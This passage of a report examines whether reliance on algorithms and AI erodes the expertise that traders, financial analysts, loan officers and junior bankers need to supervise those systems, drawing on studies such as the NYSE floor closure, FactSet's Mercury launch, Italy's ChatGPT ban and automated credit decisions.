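The choice of algorithm could matter. Suppose a trader uses one that sells £10 million of sterling every minute regardless of the price. Buyers absorb this easily in the London afternoon, but in a nearly empty market each sale pushes the price lower, and the algorithm keeps selling. A trader who knew the currency well might choose an algorithm that stops when the price moves too far, or might wait until London opened.

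This oversight skill requires knowing both the market and how the program will behave in it, so trading by hand does not fully teach it. It is also the best official support for the idea that experienced people still matter when algorithms place the orders.

The support is weak, though. The investigators hedged with "appears to have", and the staff they described also had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. Even an expert trader with a low limit may be unable to buy when everyone else is selling. The report's wording does not separate the effect of inexperience from that of the limits, and The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* notes that the report did not discuss individual banks or traders. The newspaper added that regulators had reportedly looked at the activity of a Citigroup trader in Japan. Citigroup responded that its trading operations had functioned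 appropriately in a thin market.

This is not a case of deskilling either, because the report compared night staff with the people who normally trade sterling during the day and did not suggest that either group had lost skill. Some of the night staff may never have had the chance to learn, which could be a form of never-skilling. But banks put less experienced people on the night shift long before algorithms, so staffing may be to blame rather than automation.

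### The New York Stock Exchange without its floor

If experienced people add something that algorithms cannot, the market should work less well when they leave. Researchers could test this after 23 March 2020, when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because two people had tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. Earlier closures, such as those after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading, so researchers could not use them to isolate the floor's effect.

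Two kinds of trader worked there. Floor brokers handled clients' orders and had some discretion over when and how to trade. Designated market makers had to keep offering to buy and sell the particular stocks they were responsible for, and they also ran the auctions that set the opening and closing prices.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which was already fully electronic, before and after the NYSE closed its trading floor during the pandemic. If the spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) widened by five cents for the NYSE stocks and four cents for the Nasdaq stocks, for example, the researchers would attribute four cents to the pandemic's general effect on markets and one cent to the floor's closure.

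Closing the floor made trading on the NYSE worse. Spreads widened by 11% relative to the comparison stocks, according to Money (2023), and pricing errors rose by between 2% and 6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Roesch told Money that these changes mostly affect institutions and others who trade often or in large amounts.

The method works only if NYSE and Nasdaq stocks would otherwise have moved in parallel. They may not have in March 2020, because the pandemic hit some industries much harder than others and the two exchanges listed different mixes of companies. The researchers matched similar stocks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

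Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings, which are a helpful check because they came later and brought back different people. These were presumably the reopenings the exchange described. Floor brokers returned on 26 May while market makers continued to work remotely, and NYSE (2020) guidance allowed market makers to return from 17 June. The researchers concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

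The exchange was pleased with the first day back on its trading floor. According to NYSE figures, floor brokers accounted for more than 27% of the volume in each of two difficult opening auctions, for the car-rental company Hertz and for LATAM Airlines, whose shares opened late after trading halts. Price dislocation in NYSE's opening auctions was 5% lower than in the previous week, while on Nasdaq it was 1% higher. These figures are weak evidence because they cover only one day and the exchange earns money from its floor.

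#### Better closing auctions without the floor

Hu and Murphy (2020) also studied this closure, in *Vestigial Tails?*, and reached a less favorable conclusion. They examined the closing auction, which sets the official end-of-day price and accounts for over a tenth of trading volume. In the last minutes before the auction, exchanges publish the expected price and volume so that investors can decide whether to take part.

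Under the NYSE's rules at the time, most investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change theirs until ten seconds before the close. The published figures left out the floor brokers' orders until 3:55. When the trading floor shut, these orders disappeared.

The published information then became much more accurate. The expected volume published at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the volume that finally traded. The gap between the expected and the final price shrank by about 1.06 percentage points, or almost a third. Hu and Murphy measured both changes relative to Nasdaq, and the changes reversed after the floor reopened in May.

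This seems to contradict an early version of the other study. According to its summary, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, closing the floor did the most harm in the opening and closing auctions. But the two teams measured somewhat different things. Hu and Murphy mainly asked how well the figures published in the last minutes predicted the result, while Brogaard and colleagues looked at spreads, volatility and errors in prices. Floor brokers could improve some prices by finding a buyer for a large order while making the auction harder for everyone else to predict.

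Hu and Murphy suggest another way to reconcile the results. Some market-making firms also had brokers on the floor, and the brokers' privileges in the closing auction might have partly compensated the firms for the narrow spreads they had to offer during the day. If so, the floor's benefits depended partly on its rules and fees, not just on what experienced people knew.

For a bank, a more basic limitation of the floor study is that the market makers kept working remotely after the closure, with the same knowledge as before but without contact with others on the floor. The study is therefore evidence for the value of meeting in person, and only indirectly for the value of expertise. The traders on the floor were also not checking an algorithm's output for mistakes, so we cannot use the results to estimate how many errors experienced supervisors would catch.

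If AI reduces how often risk officers talk to colleagues, they could become worse at noticing errors without forgetting anything. An officer who reads an exposure report alone gets only the information in the system. A colleague who has just spoken to a client may know that the client is about to sell a large position, which would make a normal-looking figure alarming. The researchers in New York did not test for this effect, but it fits their explanation.

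### Have traders' own skills declined?

There is no known direct evidence that traders' skills declined as algorithms spread. To find it, researchers would need to test how well traders judged a market or executed an order unaided before and after they came to rely on algorithms, or at least compare traders who relied on them to different degrees, as Ebbatson did with pilots and Dowling did with auditors.

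Most research on traders does not address whether AI erodes the expertise needed to supervise it. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017) drew on interviews with traders who use very fast algorithms, observations of their work, and how-to books. It argues that such trading still needs people, but of a different kind. The traders try to keep their emotions from interfering with the algorithms, and they develop routines to discipline themselves.

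This describes a change in the skills traders need, which is not the same as a decline. A trader who no longer knows how to shout orders in a trading pit has lost a skill, but that skill helps little in supervising an algorithm. A loss would matter for oversight if traders could no longer tell, for example, that a market had become too thin for their algorithm.

Interviews are also a poor way to detect such a loss. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012), in *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, collected the views of senior market participants for a British government project on computer trading. Senior participants can describe how the work has changed, but, like AccComp's accountants, they may not notice which skills they have lost.

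Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, set up artificial markets in which algorithms replaced some of the human traders. News about an asset's value arrived during trading, and the algorithms reacted faster than people could. Algorithms that posted offers and waited for others to accept them increased the total gains from trading, but the extra gains went to the algorithms, and the humans were no better off.

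The experiment measured prices and gains, but did not test whether people traded worse after sharing a market with algorithms. Researchers could test this by removing the algorithms for a final round and comparing the participants with others who had traded only with humans. Even then, a few rounds in a laboratory would be weak evidence of what happens to a professional over ten years.

A bank could run its own, more realistic test by replaying the market data from the night of 7 October 2016, with the currency's name and the prices disguised, and asking its traders which algorithm they would use for a large sale and when they would switch it off. The test would show whether traders on the night shift were worse than their colleagues in London. Repeating it every year with different episodes would show whether the traders' judgement was declining.

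## Financial analysts who use generative AI

Research analysts leave a clearer record of their judgement than traders do. Sell-side analysts, who work for brokers, publish company reports that forecast earnings per share, and the companies later announce the actual figures. Researchers can therefore check whether forecasts became more accurate once analysts had AI, but forecasts alone do not show what an analyst could still do without it.

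*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026), the most detailed study of this kind, concerns FactSet, a company that sells financial data to brokers and investors. On 14 December 2023, FactSet launched Mercury, an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language using FactSet's databases, draws charts and assembles presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra for it, and rival vendors took at least 11 months to offer anything comparable.

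### Richer reports after FactSet added AI

The researchers collected reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those that included a new earnings forecast and were written by analysts who had published both before and after the launch. This left 46,853 report-firm pairs, where a report on three airlines counts as three pairs. The reports came from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers, and five of the brokers produced nearly 80% of them.

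Xue and colleagues used a language model to count the sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. They then applied difference-in-differences, the same method as in the study of the New York trading floor. Reports that cited FactSet drew on about 19 sources before the launch and 24 afterwards, while the number in other reports hardly changed, so the estimated effect is about five sources. They also adjusted for the date, analyst, company and broker, so that a busy news week, for example, would not look like an effect of AI. The two groups of reports had followed mostly parallel trends in the year before the launch, as the method requires.

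By this measure, the number of sources in FactSet reports rose by 26%, topics by 24% and methods by 21%. Analysts also became 3.3 percentage points more likely to publish within three days of a company's results, in a sample where 29% of reports appeared that quickly. The gain in speed is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for monthly changes at each company, analyst and broker.

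### Less accurate forecasts from busy analysts

The forecasts in these richer reports became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. To measure this, Xue and colleagues took the median error of everyone who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, subtracted each analyst's own error, and divided by the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they vary. If the median error is 10 cents a share, the analyst's error is 6 cents and the standard deviation is 8 cents, the analyst scores 0.5.

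After the launch, the score of FactSet reports fell by 0.157 compared with other reports. In the example, that would add a little over one cent to the analyst's error. The average score in the whole sample was 0.435, presumably because newer forecasts use fresher information. The fall would remove about a third of that advantage, which is noticeable but not enough to make a typical analyst a bad one.

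The fall was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, which the researchers measured in three ways.

| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Companies the analyst covers | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (smaller team = heavier workload) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts for two or more companies on the same day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

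The table suggests that busy analysts did worse than the others, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. All three changes in the middle column are statistically significant and none in the right-hand column is, but this doesn't establish that the two columns differ from each other. The researchers' p-values for the difference between the columns are 0.029, 0.069 and 0.092. These come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, and none would then meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The three measures also overlap, since an analyst who covers many companies will more often have to revise two forecasts in a day.

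### Worse information or too much of it?

Accuracy could have fallen because the AI supplied bad information, or because it supplied more information than analysts could handle. To test these explanations, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the same earnings. They gave it the company's past results, other analysts' recent forecasts, and counts of the positive and negative signals in each report, all of which the analyst could have used. They trained the model on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

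In these tests, the human score for FactSet reports fell by an average of 0.100 after the launch, while the machine's rose by an insignificant 0.018. Its accuracy did not fall for busy analysts' reports either. If the AI had filled the reports with bad information, the machine should have done worse too. The researchers therefore infer that the information was still good, and that analysts lacked the attention to check it and combine it into a forecast.

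The model may have been poor at detecting bad information, though. It received counts of signals instead of the text, and it could rely on past earnings and other analysts' forecasts. If it relied mostly on those earnings and forecasts, its own forecasts would have been almost as accurate even with several wrong figures in the report. In a separate test, the positive and negative signals in FactSet reports predicted later earnings about as well after the launch as before, which partly answers this objection.

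The researchers also found that the signals in FactSet reports contradicted each other more often after the launch, and that reports with more contradictions had less accurate forecasts. Multiplied together, these two estimates account for only about 0.004 of the total fall of 0.157. Analysts may have had too much to read, but contradictions of this kind were at most a small part of the problem.

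Even if the information was sound, overload is only one possible explanation. The machine would also have kept its accuracy if analysts had stopped reading carefully or become worse at weighing evidence. The link with workload favours overload, but busy people are also more likely to skip checks. Xue and colleagues found that the fall was no larger in reports published within three days of an earnings announcement, and concluded that analysts were not cutting back on review to publish faster. This test is limited, because an analyst can also skim the AI's output for a report that appears a month later.

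### Citing FactSet is not the same as using its AI

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet as a source, but not who used Mercury. An analyst can take a share price from FactSet without using its AI. By the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet had over 50 clients in its preview programme for AI products, but it is unclear how many of the 21 brokers were among them.

In a small random sample, detection software flagged FactSet reports as AI-written more often after the launch, but the increase was not quite significant at the 5% level. The comparison group may have included analysts who used ChatGPT or another system. The researchers argue that such misclassification makes their estimates too small, which is true if the misclassification is unrelated to anything else that affects accuracy.

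Mercury may not be the cause of the fall in accuracy. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, while citations of Refinitiv, a competitor, fell quickly. Some analysts were probably learning to use an unfamiliar database, which could have made their forecasts worse for a while even if they never opened Mercury. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because accuracy still fell by 0.100 when the researchers classified analysts by whether they ever cited FactSet and dropped those who cited it in some years but not others.

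Even with a perfect record of AI use, this study would not show whether the analysts had lost skill, because nobody tested what they could do without AI. The data also end less than 11 months after the launch, and the average team had 16.5 years of experience, so a well-practised skill had little time to fade. If overload caused the fall, the analysts should forecast as well as before once they cover fewer companies.

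### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Evidence from Italy suggests that AI can make analysts more accurate. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that the service violated privacy law, and restored access on 28 April. The ban came without warning and had nothing to do with analysts' performance, so it works almost like an experiment.

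Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared analysts based in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. They studied 177 analysts and 112 companies, and used the country code of each analyst's office phone number to identify where the analyst worked. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast for a given company. They also issued 0.29 fewer forecasts per company each month, which is fairly small compared with the normal variation. Some may have used a virtual private network to keep using ChatGPT, in which case the effect of losing access was larger than these estimates.

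*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that forecasts became less accurate during the ban. The negative effects were greater among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. This makes it more likely that the cause was the loss of ChatGPT rather than something else that happened in Italy that month.

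Xue and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their view, analysts mostly used ChatGPT to save time on routine tasks such as summarising text, which left more attention for the forecast, whereas Mercury gave analysts more material to examine. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in country, period and kind of AI use, and neither recorded what analysts did with the time they saved.

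#### What losing the tool reveals

A ban or an outage shows how much worse people do when they suddenly lose a tool, but doing worse does not necessarily mean they have lost skill. Suppose an analyst's forecasts are wrong by an average of 10 cents a share before the analyst starts using AI and by 8 cents with it. If the error returns to 10 cents during a ban, the analyst has lost the AI's help but is as skilled as before.

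If the error rises to 12 cents, the analyst is doing worse than before AI. The cause could be lost skill, but it could also be disruption, such as a cancelled data subscription or the week needed to rebuild a spreadsheet that the AI had replaced. If the error is still 12 cents after six months with a normal workload, lost skill becomes a much better explanation.

A researcher who compared accuracy during the ban only with the months just before it would see a fall in all three cases. Bertomeu and colleagues used January to March 2023 as their baseline, when ChatGPT was already available. OpenAI had released it only four months before the ban, so analysts had hardly had time to forget how to work without it. The accountants in the AccComp case had relied on their software for years, which makes that case much stronger evidence of lost skill than a month of lower accuracy among analysts.

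A quick recovery in output can also be misleading. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study of Italian programmers whose output dipped after Italy's ChatGPT ban and recovered within days, while searches for ways around the block increased. Some programmers may have readjusted to working without ChatGPT, but others had probably regained access to it.

A larger drop in a future outage also would not prove that skills had declined. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so analysts would now lose more help in an outage even if their skills were unchanged.

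### Forecasts that combine people and machines

Other researchers have tested whether human analysts still have knowledge that a machine lacks. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. Humans did better when knowledge of an institution or industry was crucial, such as for companies in financial distress or companies valued mainly for intangible assets like patents and brands. The AI analyst had the advantage when information was transparent and plentiful.

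The researchers then added the human analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' own forecasts and did better than the machine alone in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also substantially reduced extreme errors, which should matter more to a bank than the average improvement because a few very bad forecasts can cause most of the damage.

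However, the machine combined the forecasts in this exercise, and no human reviewed its output. The result therefore shows that analysts' forecasts contained useful information, but not that analysts could have spotted the machine's mistakes. An analyst who has covered a struggling retailer for years might know that its suppliers are losing patience and still overlook a wrong figure in an AI's summary of its accounts.

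The benefit of combining human and AI forecasts also depends on their having different errors. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them cuts the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it by less than 3%. An analyst who starts from an AI's forecast and adjusts it slightly will tend to repeat the AI's mistakes. A broker could therefore lose most of the benefit of human forecasts even if every analyst could still produce a good one alone.

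### Does AI give analysts more time for judgement?

Many people in the industry expect AI to make analysts better at their jobs. *AI in Finance* (2026), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, gives the example of an AI system that extracts details of executive pay and governance from the documents companies send to shareholders. An analyst who used to copy these details into a table can now question the results, correct errors, bring in other sources and look for risks across a whole portfolio.

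Generative AI could build analysts' expertise as well as save them time. Copying figures teaches an experienced analyst very little. If AI does it, the analyst can examine more companies, consider more explanations for each set of results and make more forecasts. Companies report their earnings every quarter, so the analyst gets feedback on those forecasts far sooner than a lender does on loans. AI may also find evidence the analyst would never have looked for, and an analyst who regularly sees how an industry's problems affect its companies may learn to anticipate them.

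The FactSet results fit the first part of this argument, since reports covered more topics and used more methods. But if analysts had used AI to improve their judgement, we would expect better forecasts, at least from those who covered fewer companies and so had time to think. Their forecasts improved by only 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to +0.22. That range includes both a useful gain and a loss nearly as large as the average loss. Expertise might also take longer than 11 months to develop or fade.

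One reason for the disappointing result may be that analysts who use AI have to check information instead of collecting it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, studied earnings forecasts made by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The model focused on similar parts of a company's announcement to those a human would choose, but this did not always make its forecasts more accurate. It reasoned well with numbers in some contexts and poorly in others. An analyst needs good judgement from the start to tell these contexts apart.

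In a survey of analysts by Christ, Kim and Yip, cited by Xue and colleagues, only 9% said AI made forecasts more accurate, while 55% were concerned about accuracy or bias.

The Italian ban and the work of Cao and colleagues are more encouraging. Cao and colleagues found that analysts caught up with the machine after "alternative data" (information from outside the usual company reports) became available, if their employers had built AI capabilities. But these analysts had AI tools when they made the forecasts, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from better tools, greater expertise or both.

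Some of the tedious work may also be more useful than it looks, because an analyst who compiles ten years of profits by hand may notice that the company changed its definition of profit in the sixth year. The CFA Institute article acknowledges that analysts need strong foundational knowledge to use AI well. So the argument is most convincing for experienced analysts who already have that knowledge and whose employers do not use the time saved to assign them more companies. Even for them, the argument is a reasonable prediction, not a finding.

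### Data that would show deskilling

As with traders, researchers would have to test analysts' unassisted performance before and after they start relying on AI. The analysts should have enough time and a normal workload during the tests, so that overload cannot explain a poor result. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because some years are harder to forecast than others. A large broker could create one by giving an AI system to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest a year or two later.

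The broker should record when analysts actually use the AI, which Xue and colleagues could not do. If the heaviest users get steadily worse at forecasting without it, while the comparison group does not, deskilling would be the most likely explanation. If overload is the cause instead, forecasts made with AI should get worse soon after the launch and recover when analysts' workload falls.

Earnings forecasts are a noisy measure of skill, however, since even an excellent analyst cannot predict a factory fire. In the FactSet sample, individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, almost ten times the average fall. By a rough calculation that treats forecasts as independent, a study would need about 1,400 forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. An average team in the sample produces about 110 forecasts a year, so the broker would need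 about 13 teams in each group to work without AI for a year, which few employers would agree to.

A broker could learn more from an afternoon exercise in which analysts review, without AI, the original accounts of a company that later admitted overstating its profits. The broker would record whether they noticed the problem and could explain it. Unlike a forecast, the exercise has a known answer, and it tests the skill an analyst needs when an AI uses a company's figures without checking them.

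## Loan officers who review automated credit decisions

Loan officers find out the results of their decisions much later than analysts do, if at all. What they can learn also depends on how much of the decision the lender leaves to them after a machine assesses the applicant.

### A bank that took the decision away from its consultants

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) studied a German banking group with about 135,000 employees, which it calls Main Finance. The bank's loan consultants had used software whose recommendations they could change or ignore. In 2017 the supplier launched a version, called CleverLoan in the study, that decided private loans of up to $100,000 itself. The bank wanted to compete with faster online lenders, and it blamed high default rates on its consultants' subjective judgements. *Unintended Consequences of Introducing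 AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) had described these problems.

The researchers give the example of a man who wants $80,000 to renovate his house and whose consultant has known him for years. Under the old system, she would have looked through his papers, noticed an occasional overdraft and a loan from another bank, and approved the request anyway. Now she types in his age, job, marital status and a few other details. Within minutes the screen shows a rejection and a script for explaining it. He offers to pay a higher interest rate, but she has no way to accept.

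Neither the consultants nor the bank's managers could see how CleverLoan reached its decisions. Only a few people at the supplier knew the rules, and what human oversight remained had moved there from the bank. When the system learned from repayment records that recent arrivals in Germany defaulted more often, the supplier's management board approved a new rule, and CleverLoan stopped lending to anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months.

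In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier. Most of the consultants who had once made loan decisions felt that the system had deskilled them, and one compared the job to that of a "data entry assistant". Consultants who had come from the front desk or had recently joined the bank were much happier. They could advise on loans after a short training course. One said that because the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes", and somebody who believes that is unlikely to look for the system's mistakes.

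The veterans used "deskilled" roughly as Bainbridge did, to mean that the job now demanded less skill. Nobody tested whether they had become worse at judging borrowers, and two years may be too short for a large decline. Some said they could cope if the system went offline but the newcomers would be helpless. That is plausible, but the researchers also saw it as a way for veterans to set themselves apart. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because the bank had deliberately created a job in which newcomers did not need to learn how to assess a loan. Strich and colleagues warn that system errors might go undetected as a result, but they report no such cases.

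Some veteran consultants got around CleverLoan by changing the data they entered. If it rejected a customer who had lived in Germany for one year, a consultant could change the entry to two years and might get an approval. The supplier noticed such patterns and tolerated them up to a point. These consultants were still exercising judgement, but secretly, so nobody could ask for their reasons or check whether the customers repaid more often than the system predicted.

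Even so, the researchers reported that after the change, default rates fell, profitability rose, and customers could get their money the same day instead of waiting weeks. The bank also planned to automate other lending, including commercial loans. As with AccComp's accounting software, staff may lose expertise while the usual measures of performance improve.

### Lenders who could adjust the model's recommendation

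Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the opposite policy. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, known as trade credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit and invited them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw no change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

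Before one group of lenders got the slider, the credit customers actually used differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average in both groups. Lenders with the slider then moved about 18 percentage points further from the recommendation than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted credit towards customers the model rated as riskier, without lending more in total.

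Despite that shift, late payments fell by 13% more than in the comparison group over the next two months. The lenders also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit-rating company, improved by two to three points out of 100.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts. The additional discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media. This suggests that lenders helped where they had information the model lacked. A supplier may visit a customer's premises or hear about its future orders, while the model has little data on a small firm that publishes nothing.

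However, when lenders had discretion, late payments and credit scores got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Total sales orders rose sharply, so the lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The summary of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports stronger effects in competitive markets but does not separate risk from sales, so it is unclear whether the bad result for these customers remained after revision.

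Both groups were already departing from the recommendation by about half, so the experiment compares some discretion with more, not a machine alone with a machine and a human. The slider also came with an email, a webinar and a prompt to think about each customer, and the prompt may have helped as much as the freedom to adjust. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board, although random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss. The lenders were contributing knowledge that the model lacked, which takes a different skill from noticing that it has misread a set of accounts.

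### Bankers who followed fair and unfair advice equally

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, of whom 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

The "borrowers" were members of the public who had played a game. Each received 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return any number of them to the lender. The average player returned 108. The researchers trained two AI models to predict who would return the most. The "fair" model used age, education, income and a questionnaire score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

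Each banker made 12 choices between two borrowers and earned money according to what the chosen borrowers had returned. The researchers randomly gave bankers no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI, and told those with an AI whether it took account of gender and nationality. The human resources staff did the same with job applicants.

| Bankers | Average points returned by the borrowers they chose | If they had always followed the AI |
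|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109 | |
| Fair AI | 107 | 115 |
| Generic AI | 110 | 120 |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They still did not filter out the bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), which combines results from both professions, found that people without AI slightly favoured women, while people with the generic AI favoured men and chose fewer Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared.

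People mostly ignored the generic AI's advice but still passed on its bias, because the AI always pushed in the same direction and even weak influence added up over thousands of choices. The researchers attribute the low compliance to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias.

However, the bankers may have had no relevant skill to apply. Those without AI did not do significantly better than chance. Guessing how much of a windfall a stranger will give back is very different from reading a company's accounts, and the bankers knew only the few characteristics of each borrower shown on the screen. The AI's advantage is probably overstated too, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people.

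In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them how well they or the AI had done. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This matters because the EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

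### When disagreement helps

| | Strich and colleagues | Costello and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people change the result? | No, except by entering false data | Yes, within their employer's rules | Yes, completely |
| Did they know anything the AI did not? | Often, about customers they had known for years | Yes, from doing business with the customer | No |
| Result | Fewer defaults, but newcomers had little need to learn lending | Fewer late payments, mainly among little-known firms | No gain in repayments, and the AI's bias got through |

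The three studies used different people, loans and measures, so they cannot show which policy is best. But they suggest that giving people authority improves decisions only if those people also know something useful. The bankers in the experiment had full authority but no useful knowledge to add, and the bank's consultants often knew something useful that they had no authority to act on.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines an online lender to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests differed from the lender's.

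Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. The officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The bankers in the European experiment constantly disagreed with their AI and gained nothing from it, so scepticism probably helps only officers who have a sound basis for it.

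People can also make lending worse. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by humans. Humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

Some lenders automate the easy cases and send the difficult ones to people. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, describes an arrangement in which risk analysts review unclear cases and can reach a different decision from the algorithm's. It argues that analysts can consider things an algorithm overlooks, such as a temporary drop in income during parental leave. That may well be true of a particular case, but the fact that a case is unclear doesn't necessarily mean an analyst will judge it better than the algorithm. To find out, a lender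 would have to compare the analysts' results with the algorithm's on those cases specifically, and loan results arrive slowly or not at all.

### Feedback that comes late or never

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if the officer approves the loan, whatever the AI recommended. Suppose an officer rejects 20 applicants a year whom the AI would have approved, and 19 of them would have repaid. The bank has avoided one default and lost the interest on 19 good loans. The officer never learns which of them would have repaid, and so can believe for a whole career that this caution protects the bank.

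Loan officers find out about mistaken approvals slowly. If defaults on a five-year loan were spread evenly over its term, only a fifth of them would have appeared by the end of the first year. By then, the officer may have forgotten why the file looked convincing or moved to another job. The borrower may also have defaulted because of a recession that nobody could have foreseen, so a default doesn't necessarily show that the officer misjudged the file.

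The same delay makes it hard for a manager to notice that an officer's judgement is getting worse. Imagine an officer who approves 200 loans a year, of which 4% eventually default. After years of relying on AI, the officer becomes careless and the rate rises to 6%. The bank should then expect 12 defaults from a year's loans instead of eight. But an officer whose judgement had not changed would have 12 or more about one year in ten by chance.

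The bank would need roughly 1,900 loans from before the decline and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than nine years of one officer's work for each set, plus the time the last loans take to mature. A bank can get an answer sooner by pooling the results of many officers, but only about the group as a whole.

Costello and colleagues could measure results within two months because trade credit is short-term and suppliers report late payments every month. A bank can also watch for early missed payments. These help it spot borrowers who were in trouble from the start, but they are much less useful for spotting a company that will pay on time for three years and then collapse.

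An AI that learns from repayment records has the same blind spot. Once CleverLoan stopped lending to people who had been in Germany for less than six months, it received no new evidence on whether they would repay, so a bad rule could have lasted indefinitely. Consultants who falsified a customer's length of residence may have produced some of the only relevant evidence, but the system would have recorded it as evidence about longer-term residents. To find out whether its rejections are right, a lender has to lend to some of the people it would normally reject, and it will lose some of that money.

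The AI can also hide a decline in loan officers' skill, much as AccComp's software did. An officer who approves whatever the AI recommends will have the same default rate as the AI, so that rate won't show whether the officer can still judge loans well.

A bank could partly avoid the delay by giving officers loan applications from six or seven years ago, with the names removed, and comparing their answers with what happened to the borrowers. The officers would get feedback the same day. But the bank knows the outcomes only for people who received a loan, so the exercise could test whether officers recognise bad borrowers among those it accepted, but not whether they would turn away good applicants it had rejected.

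## Junior bankers who learn the job with AI

When the German bank automated its private loans, newcomers no longer needed to learn how to assess a borrower. Investment banks still want their recruits to become experts, but are giving them AI that does much of the work earlier recruits learned from.

In an investment bank, "analyst" is the most junior rank, usually held for two or three years after university. Associates and vice presidents check the analysts' work, and some analysts are later promoted and do the checking. If analysts who learn the job with AI never learn to do the work alone, which is called never-skilling, the bank may not discover it until they are supervising others.

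### What analysts learned from routine work

Analysts build financial models, which are spreadsheets that project a company's profits, cash and debts. Suppose an analyst expects a company's annual sales to rise from €100 million to €120 million, and customers take 90 days to pay. At any time, customers will then owe the company about €30 million, up from €25 million, so €5 million of the new sales has not arrived as cash. If the analyst forgets to subtract that €5 million from cash, the balance sheet will not balance, and the analyst may spend an evening looking for the reason. Afterwards, the analyst will probably remember that a fast-growing company can report a profit and still run out of money.

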